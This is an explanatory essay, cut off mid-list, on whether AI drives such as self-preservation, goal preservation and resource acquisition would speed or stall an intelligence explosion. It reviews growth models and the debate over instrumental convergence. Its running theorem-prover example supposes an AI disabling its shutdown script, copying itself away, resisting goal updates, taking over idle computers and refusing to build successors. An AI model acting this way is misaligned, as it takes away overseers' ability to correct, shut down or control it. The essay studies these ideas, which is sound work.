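# How AI Drives Such as Self-Preservation Affect an Intelligence Explosion

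## What an intelligence explosion is and what counts as a drive

An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Much of the writing on the subject concerns ability, such as how good the machines are at research, how fast their computers run and how hard the next improvement is to find. A separate question is whether the speed or result of an intelligence explosion depends on the AI wanting anything for itself, such as to keep running, to keep its present goals or to have more computers. Here, an AI "wants" something if it reliably acts to bring it about, whether or not it has feelings.

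Suppose operators tell an AI to prove a theorem, and partway through it reads in a memo that they will switch it off at six o'clock. It might keep working until six and then stop, copy itself to another machine, or disable the shutdown script. If the AI can also program well enough to build a better theorem-prover, the reason for its reaction to the memo could affect whether it builds one and what it builds.

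### Good's argument and its condition

The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

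That conclusion holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later writers often cut from the quotation, as Gizmodo pointed out. In a report six years earlier, Good had already written that what mattered was to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. Docility concerns what a machine pursues, and nothing in the argument about machine design implies that a machine would be docile. Good's claim that people could stop inventing things and rely on the results depends on docility, but the explosion itself could happen without it.

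The philosopher David Chalmers saw that motivation also matters at an earlier step. In Good's reasoning, each machine *can* build a better one. A sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of" (Chalmers, 2010, *The Singularity*). Chalmers used "defeater" for anything that stops a human or artificial system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational, meaning that the system is disinclined to build the next machine or someone actively prevents it. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely to stop an explosion, though he found it far from obvious that anything would. An AI's motivations could therefore affect whether machines keep building better ones at all, as well as who benefits if they do.

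### Recursive self-improvement

The philosopher Toby Ord writes Good's argument as a chain in which AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on, with each system better at AI research than the last. The usual name for this loop is recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term very broadly, whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains fizzle out or explode.

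The loop can take two forms, so the "self" in the name can mislead. An AI can edit its own files or build a separate successor. The theorem-prover could rewrite the code that guides its own search, or write the training program for a new prover and leave itself unchanged.

Self-editing has the longer history as a formal idea. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI", a system whose improvements increase its capacity to improve further, and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after formally proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Working systems relax this requirement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, tests each change to itself by experiment and keeps an archive of varied versions so that several lines of development can continue at once. *A Survey on Self-Improving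 Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), which covers this system, counts a process as recursive if the change the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. Under this test, a better prover that writes the next prover counts as recursive, but a better proof saved to disk does not.

Successor-building is closer to the way AI companies work. Ord observes that the leading companies increasingly talk of having each AI system do more of the work of designing the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that doesn't require any single program to rewrite itself. The loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The same work cautions that a growing AI share of research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained loop. Partial forms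 may already exist. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues think it plausible, in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), that AI systems already help to create better training data for later models.

An AI's drive to stay in operation seems much more likely to interfere with building a successor than with editing its own code. An AI that edits its own code still exists afterwards, although its goals may have changed. If it builds a successor instead, its operators may retire it once the successor works.

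### Takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and its speed is how long that passage takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the possibilities into three bands in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group, summarises:

- a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries;
- a moderate takeoff lasts months or years;
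- a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days.

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. The speed determines how people can respond. A takeoff lasting decades would leave time to create new laws and institutions, but in one lasting minutes people could use only what they had already prepared.

Recent forecasts fall mostly in the middle band. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites the AI Futures Model, whose median estimates for a full-speed takeoff run from 9 to 18 months, with 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Forecasts should be compared with care because researchers do not all measure the same thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates growth in capability from the spread of AI through the economy, and describes a case in which progress inside laboratories is fast but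 outsiders see little of it. Takeoff, as defined above, refers only to growth in capability.

Bostrom also defined a crossover, the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from work that others do on it. Before the crossover, the motives that set the pace are mostly those of developers and their funders. After it, any drives the AI has can affect the pace far more, though the size of their effect also depends on the growth equations that link ability to further research.

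### Two lists of drives

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the best-known account of what such systems might pursue. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A drive in this sense is a standing tendency that shows up across many tasks, and the word "unless" leaves room for designers to remove it. Omohundro's own illustration, in Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, was a chess-playing robot that resists anyone unplugging it, since an unplugged robot wins no games. The theorem-prover will do as well. Omohundro's list, in order, runs:

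- Self-improvement. The prover studies its own code and speeds up its search, which helps with every later step.
- Rationality. It works out how much it values a short proof against an early one, and stops wasting time by going back and forth between them.
- Preserving its utility function, the scale on which it ranks outcomes. It blocks an update that would set it to maximising chess wins.
- Protecting its measure of success from corruption. It does not just set the "theorem proved" flag to true and stop, a short cut that Omohundro compared to rats pressing a lever wired to their pleasure centres.
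- Self-protection. It copies itself elsewhere before six o'clock.
- Acquiring resources and using them efficiently. It takes over idle computers and wastes none of their time.

The last item has an ancestor in a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who suggested that a machine set on solving the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more supercomputers. (An AI-assisted proof arrived in November 2026 and needed rather less.)

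Four years after Omohundro's paper appeared, Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, offered a shorter list under a more careful name. Bostrom called the items convergent instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. The instrumental goals on the list are convergent because they would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom gave five:

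- Self-preservation. A prover that is still running tomorrow can finish the proof tomorrow.
- Goal-content integrity, or goal preservation. The prover avoids retraining that would leave it indifferent to theorems.
- Cognitive enhancement. It learns an unfamiliar branch of geometry because the missing step may lie there.
- Technological perfection. It designs a chip that checks more lines of proof for the same electricity.
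- Resource acquisition. It earns money and rents more servers.

Bostrom considered the idea the same as Omohundro's but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that an agent feels and can sometimes resist through willpower. Nobody would say that a typical person has a drive to file a tax return, although filing one is a convergent instrumental goal for most people in modern societies. His objection is a good one, but "drive" remains the usual word, and it covers instrumental goals such as filing a tax return as well as urges such as hunger.

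Bostrom's claims are also more qualified than Omohundro's. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for greater intelligence of its own. An agent may even rewrite its final goals, for instance to make a promise that others can verify, and Omohundro allowed a similar exception. Bostrom argued that cognitive enhancement becomes much more valuable to an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. An intelligence explosion would put its leading system in roughly that position. The argument that real systems will acquire any of these drives is disputed.

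### Instrumental drives, intrinsic drives and lookalikes

Suppose the theorem-prover does disable the shutdown script at five to six. At least three explanations fit.

An AI whose goal is to prove a theorem may have an instrumental drive to survive, because it can't prove the theorem if it is switched off. Staying on is worth only as much as it adds to the chance of a proof. Bostrom observed that software can easily copy itself and change bodies, so preserving its goals may matter more to an AI than keeping any particular program running.

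An AI may have an intrinsic drive for self-preservation, meaning that it pursues survival for its own sake. Humans often seem to value survival this way. Bostrom stressed that artificial agents need not, since a designer can build one that places no final value on its own existence.

Or the prover may have no survival drive of either kind. Perhaps its training rewarded finished tasks, and it learned to remove whatever interrupts one, such as an error message, a full disk or a shutdown script. Removing the script would look like self-preservation to anyone reading the log, but the prover would have no standing tendency to survive and would treat any other obstacle to the task the same way.

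A single incident cannot separate these explanations, because all three produce the same disabled script. Changing the circumstances can help. Each explanation predicts a different pattern, at least in a simplified case:

| Change in the circumstances | Instrumental drive | Intrinsic drive | Finishing the task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof is already complete | Accepts the switch-off | Resists | Accepts the switch-off |
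| Another system will finish the proof | Accepts the switch-off | Resists | May carry on regardless |
| Operators state that shutdown comes before the proof | May still resist | Resists | Probably stops |

Real cases will be harder to classify. An AI with an instrumental drive may not stop when it completes a proof, because it could always check the proof once more. Bostrom made this point about an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep testing whether it had really made 32, and keep acquiring resources for the tests, as long as it had nothing better to do. A system could also have both an instrumental drive and a habit of finishing tasks.

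The explanations differ most in what they predict about a successor. A prover that preserves itself only to prove the theorem could accept a better prover as its replacement, if it expected the new one to pursue the same theorem. A prover that values running for its own sake would have a reason to object even then. A prover that merely finishes the tasks it is given would build the successor if asked, because that would be its task.

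### Three cases

An intelligence explosion could happen even if the AI had no drives. Chalmers described an AI that answers questions or carries out specified tasks but has no goals of its own, though he doubted whether such systems would be feasible and expected any explosion that relied on them to be limited. The theorem-prover in this case stops at six, and the loop continues only if its operators order a better one.

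Drives might instead push the loop forward. The prover builds a successor and looks for more computers without waiting for an order, because both bring the proof closer. Chalmers considered whether a single AI smarter than humans would be enough to make an explosion inevitable if it greatly valued creating even smarter AI. He thought it might well be if it were the first such system, but that other AI systems might be able to control it if it came later.

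Drives might also hold the loop back. Chalmers allowed that an AI might be intelligent enough to see that creating successors was against its interests. The attachment to the theorem that led one prover to build a successor could lead another to refuse. The second prover knows how to write a better one, but doesn't because it cannot be sure that the new system would care about the theorem or that the operators would leave the old one running.

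## What sets the speed of an intelligence explosion

Two theorem-provers of equal ability could improve at very different speeds, depending on how much work goes into the next version and how hard that version is to make. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put these two quantities into one relation:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, whether by developers or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so it is high when a lot of effort brings a small gain. Bostrom gave no units for either, so the relation between them is useful for organising an argument but not for predicting a date.

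Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence, and the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes. Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), a reply to Bostrom, compares two cases. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system devotes a constant share of its intelligence to self-improvement, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth becomes approximately linear instead of explosive.

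Benthall expected recalcitrance to be high, at least for an AI working alone. The argument concerned prediction, a skill that most other tasks need. An ideal predictor starts from prior beliefs and updates them on data, so its performance depends on its prior, its data, and how accurately and quickly it calculates the update. Accuracy can't improve once the calculation is exact, and hardware limits speed. The predictor can't improve its prior by thinking harder, because a prior is whatever it believes before it learns anything. It can gather better data only by interacting with the outside world. Benthall concluded that an AI could not improve itself very much by rewriting its own algorithms.

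These ceilings are real, but Benthall did not estimate how far away they are. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a modelling study from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that AI training could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient after AI takes over all AI research. The point about priors is also weaker for an AI that builds successors, since it can train many candidates with different starting assumptions and keep those that learn best.

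The point about data has held up better. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, models get around this shortage by generating their own attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. They can learn in much the same way in AI research, but in biology the feedback is slower and costs more.

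### The growth equation

Later writers replaced optimization power and recalcitrance with quantities they could try to measure. A common starting point is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r captures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before:

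| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long | Straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as long | Rises with the square of time |
| 1 | The same | Exponential |
| 1.4 | About three-quarters as long | Reaches a vertical asymptote |
| 2 | Half as long | Reaches a vertical asymptote |

With r below 1, capability keeps growing but each doubling takes longer. With r above 1, the doubling times shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical asymptote at month 24, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects real capability to become infinite. The equation only has to fit well until growth reaches some limit,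 and by then A may have grown enormously.

### Where r comes from

The economist Charles Jones supplied the parts of r in a 1995 model of how research produces technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, it makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks over time.

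While people do the research, L grows slowly. Once AI can do it, L depends on A. Research labour is then the compute available for research, C, multiplied by the research that each unit of compute performs, which is what A measures in this version of the model:

L = CA

Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, δC^λ is constant and corresponds to k, so the exponent is r = 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 when λ is greater than β, which means the extra labour from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

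Holding compute fixed isolates the fastest part of the loop. Chan and colleagues note that a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately. New chips, however, take years of manufacturing and construction. Ord adds that A in this derivation measures efficiency, so strictly the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. An AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, so the result is something of a lower bound.

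### Generation time

Feedback takes time, but the growth equation assumes that every gain feeds back immediately. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, the time the sound takes to reach the microphone. In AI research, each step can take months or years. In August 2026, Ord worked out how much this delay matters, using the generation time, which is how long one pass around the self-improvement loop takes.

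Suppose every generation takes a year. By any given date, only a finite number of generations have finished, and each has added a finite amount of capability. Total capability is therefore always finite, and its curve has no vertical asymptote, however large the gain per generation. The same is true if generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum.

Growth can still be extremely fast. If each generation adds the square of current capability, the continuous equation reaches infinity in a finite time, while the stepwise version grows doubly exponentially. Doubly exponential growth eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord found that continuous equations produce it only in a narrow range of cases, but that it is the normal result of increasing returns in loops with a fixed generation time.

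Ord's Singularity Theorem states exactly when a stepwise loop does reach a vertical asymptote. It requires both of these conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, since it lets infinitely many steps finish in a finite time.
- The gains in capability add up to infinity. This is the boundlessness condition.

An asymptote requires both conditions, however easily one of them is met. If generations take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if each generation multiplies capability by an astronomical factor. If the times shrink only slightly faster, so that the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and there is an asymptote even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability.

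The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 that meets both conditions. Computing speeds had been doubling at a steady rate, and Solomonoff imagined AIs taking over the research behind this growth. Suppose the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run on chips twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on. After four years they would have completed infinitely many doublings. The example leaves out the rising difficulty of making faster chips and the time it takes to build them, as Ord acknowledges.

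Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting the software that manages its own prompts and tools, but they improve only a small part of the system and their gains would soon run out. Designing better training for a new model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. Ord therefore expects growth to speed up while generation time falls, continue as a very fast exponential once that time reaches its minimum, and level off as capability nears some ceiling. Even without an asymptote, a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

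### Estimates of r

Most published estimates use the letter r for a slightly different quantity, λ ÷ β, which is more clearly called the returns ratio. It is roughly the number of times software doubles in quality each time cumulative research on it doubles. The returns ratio and the exponent both pass 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ at other values.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the threshold with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and each doubling of efficiency lets twice as many AIs run on the same hardware. If the first three doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If they need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model reaches infinity after 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but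 in the second the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers each doubling needs.

Researchers estimate the real ratio by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The research group Epoch found a ratio of about 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole was 1 to 4. They lowered this to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more computers to work with every year.

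Davidson and Houlden reached a median of 1.2 in several steps. They doubled the 1.4 for image recognition, because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, then raised the result to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They lowered it to 3 and then 1.7 because the amount of hardware would stop growing, and finally to 1.2 because easy gains run out. Several of these adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, and some are guesses, so the median is weak evidence that the true value is above 1. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they use it to estimate a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, assuming nobody pauses it.

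With a ratio below 1, progress could still be fast for a while before it slows. Eth and Davidson calculate that with a ratio of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which put the ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Averaging the underlying figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and no other bottleneck appears, AI progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, while λ is supposed to account for duplicated effort. With λ set to 1 and the ratio unchanged, the same speedup takes about 23 months.

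The newest estimate questions whether a single ratio is enough. In the standard model, many weak researchers can always replace one excellent researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model requires two things to improve fast enough:

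- Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of compute performs on tasks AI can already do. If only efficiency improves, progress stalls on the tasks that still need people.
- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks.

Capability and efficiency each have their own returns ratio, and both ratios must exceed 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli cautions against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and come from different periods.

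Better data would narrow these ranges. But according to Ord's analysis, returns measured over a few years can't show whether growth has an asymptote, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop.

### The dispute over compute

AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million extra AI researchers sharing the same machines would spend most of their time waiting to use them. Tadepalli's model does not include this constraint.

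Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested it with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, they looked at how far the companies shifted from people to machines. This gives the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labour can readily stand in for compute and below 1 if research needs both. They fitted two models:

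- In the first, research uses compute of any kind. The elasticity came out at 2.58, so labour can replace compute, and an explosion needs only λ greater than β.
- In the second, research uses experiments close in size to the largest current models. The elasticity was about zero, so extra labour is useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

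The two results support opposite conclusions, and we can't tell from the data which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They warn that this assumption could make the second result badly wrong.

The disagreement is over whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, better algorithms also make frontier models larger, so the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same. Extrapolation would help only if AI researchers kept getting better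 at learning from small experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, which seems right.

Acceleration is more likely if compute can grow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add a second loop, in which higher economic output pays for more research, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if automation advances fast enough. Ord's theorem implies that a real loop would reach that singularity only if its generation times also shrank towards zero, so the six years are better read as the time until growth becomes extremely fast.

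Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop. But the two chip loops are slower because they depend on factories.

### A baseline for comparison

This example uses illustrative numbers, not a forecast, to compare the effects of different drives. Ten generations of AI each double capability. The first takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, with a minimum of 1 month.

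| Generation | Length in months | Total months so far | Capability compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 2× |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 4× |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 8× |
| 4 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 16× |
| 5 | 1 | 23.5 | 32× |
| 6 to 10 | 1 each | 28.5 | 1,024× |

The ten generations take 28.5 months, compared with just under 24 without the floor. The floor has a larger effect on the number of generations completed by month 24, which would be unlimited without it but is only five with it. After that, the loop goes on doubling once a month.

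Halving is a generous assumption because it corresponds to r = 2, which in Jones's model requires no duplicated effort and no increase in the difficulty of ideas. If each generation instead took 76% as long as the last, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the same ten generations would take about 47 months. The floor may also be generous, since Chan and colleagues report that training runs can currently last three months or more. A three-month floor would lengthen the baseline to 42 months.

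### Where motives could enter

None of the symbols in these equations stands for a motive. Benthall held that an explosion requires a system with the motivation to raise its own intelligence, although motivation alone would not be enough. Nothing in the growth equations requires it. An hour of AI research counts the same whether the AI wants a better successor or its developers have ordered one. Motives matter only if they change the numbers that go into the equations, and they could do so in four places:

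- Effort given to AI research. The step L = CA assumes that all the compute in C is working on better AI. If an AI, or the company running it, spends half of that compute on something else, L falls by half and progress slows by a factor of 2^λ.
- Compute available. Doubling C speeds progress up by the same factor, whether developers buy the machines or an escaped AI takes them over. A single windfall changes k and leaves r alone. If an AI kept acquiring compute as its capability grew, r would rise as well, so a standing drive to gather resources could matter more than one large haul.
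- Generation time. Training and testing set a minimum, and people can impose waits on top of it. An AI in a hurry might skip tests, while a cautious one might add some.
- Whether the loop continues at all. The baseline assumes that each generation builds the next. If the fourth refused, or chose to pause, capability would stay at 16 times its starting level for as long as the refusal lasted, no matter how favourable r was.

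## Why advanced AI might acquire drives, and the objections

The growth equations leave room for motives but give no reason to expect an AI to have any. The best-known reason is the instrumental convergence argument, which goes back to Omohundro and Bostrom. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lays out the part about survival as three claims, each meant to support the next:

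1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent has a better chance of reaching its goal if it survives.
2. Agents with a wide range of goals are therefore likely to pursue survival.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the argument as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes. A robot that wants to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being shut down, even if it didn't fear death.

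### Does survival help with most goals?

Exceptions are easy to find. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an AI that wants only its own destruction, and another that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. The second has no use for better technology or extra resources, since getting them would delay the milk. Defenders can accept both cases because they claim only that survival, resources and similar aims help with *most* goals.

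A more basic objection is that nobody has said what "help" means. Sharadin (2024) points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument needs an account of what it takes to promote a goal. Sharadin considers two accounts, one based on probability and the other on how well an act fits the goal, and argues that either one undermines the frightening conclusions. The first claim still seems to hold for the theorem-prover, though, as long as no other system will finish the proof.

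### From useful to pursued

Something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars helpful but is unlikely to try to make it, because the time it would take matters more. Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a person with many uses for money may still refuse to rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, out of concern for other people, fairness and the law.

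The same could be true of an AI with several goals. If the prover wants a proof and also wants to respect its operators' wishes, disabling the shutdown script would help with the first goal but conflict with the second. To predict what it will do, we would have to know its goals and how much weight it gives each one, and the convergence argument doesn't provide that information.

Defenders reply that they claim only that the incentive exists, other things being equal. A prover with a second goal still has a reason to stay on, and the second goal has to outweigh that reason every time the two conflict. This seems right, but it makes the argument depend on how well training instils the competing goals, not just on how rational agents behave in general. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about that training. When asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly,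 GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to speed up trials. This is weak evidence, since what a chatbot says it would do may not match what it does when it has a task to finish.

### Counting goals

Several researchers have tried to show mathematically that AI systems would pursue goals such as self-preservation, and not only that these goals would be useful to them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite set of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. They asked which moves would be best if the rewards were shuffled among the states.

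A small example comes from Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Pac-Man stands at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can choose between a cherry and an apple. Assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings in every possible order:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
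| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Survival is the better choice in four of the six cases only because two of the three endings lie on the right. If 99 of 100 endings lay on the right, survival would be the better choice in 99% of cases.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version. If the options after one move include a copy of the options after another, then the first move is best under at least as many shufflings of the rewards as the second. Shutdown is usually a state the agent can never leave, so avoiding it is best under most shufflings, at least for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward.

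They also defined power as, roughly, the average reward an agent could obtain from a state across many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off has only one possible reward, which averages 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two states to stay in takes the better reward, which averages 2/3.

These proofs cover only agents that act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli extended them to any "retargetable" decision procedure, meaning one whose settings can be rearranged so that it switches from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose Pac-Man dies if he goes left, and he goes left only when a setting numbered from 1 to 6 is 1. He isn't maximising anything, but he survives on five of the six settings. A procedure that goes left whatever its settings is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will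 be more retargetable, since a useful method can train a system for many tasks.

Thorstad objects that the result depends on how we count endings. If the ghost led to three different game-over screens, three of the five endings would lie on the left, and 60% of shufflings would favour dying. Thorstad's own example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most goals would then favour going to Dreamland. If real agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would instead see that one sheep-counting state is much like another, then we can infer little about their choices from the number of states.

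A second objection is that developers don't give an AI its goals by rearranging values at random. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour one of the crimes, but that doesn't mean the person is decent by luck. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward, though they thought it might still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner has since become more sceptical of the wider case for alarm. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner found too little evidence that future language models would pose an existential risk without someone prompting them towards large-scale tasks.

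The theorems do show that shutdown avoidance needs no exotic goal. They can't tell us how often training will produce it.

### Two philosophers, two answers

Tarsney and Gallow both asked what a rational agent would choose if we knew nothing about its goals, and they disagree about survival.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) measures power by the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. A surviving agent can do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, and it usually has many other options. An agent with randomly chosen goals is therefore more likely than not to prefer survival, and in the typical case it is almost certain to. It would accept some risk of a bad outcome to survive.

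Gallow finds no such bias in a one-off choice between two acts, where random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. With three or more acts, the agent is biased towards those that leave less to chance, but the bias can be slight. In one illustration, the agent picks the most predictable act about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%. Gallow also finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards having more choices later, but none towards survival, resources or self-enhancement as such.

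Tarsney and Gallow disagree largely because Tarsney assumes that staying alive and doing nothing has the same outcome as being destroyed, while Gallow treats these as different outcomes that the agent might value differently. A theorem-proving AI could, in principle, prefer being off to sitting idle. Tarsney's assumption seems closer to the truth for an AI whose goals concern the outside world, such as whether a proof exists. Gallow's one-off choices also leave out the main advantage of pursuing an instrumental goal, which is being better placed for the next decision. The bias towards options that keep later choices open accounts for some of that advantage, and it will often favour survival.

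Tarsney's support also has limits, because no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict which one an agent with unknown goals will prefer. An agent that likes most outcomes mainly wants protection from the few it hates, while one that dislikes most outcomes wants the ability to bring about the few it loves. If we don't know which kind of agent we have built, we can't always predict which sort of power it will seek.

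### From pursuing survival to resisting shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that quite ordinary preferences can lead an agent to interfere with its off switch. In what Thornley calls a Shutdown-Influencing State, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. As Thorstad restates the theorem, it rests on six assumptions:

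- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It favours gambles that give a higher chance of the result it prefers.
- It doesn't mind when probability shifts between results it is indifferent between.
- It plans backwards, by predicting its later choices and using them to decide what to do now.
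- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

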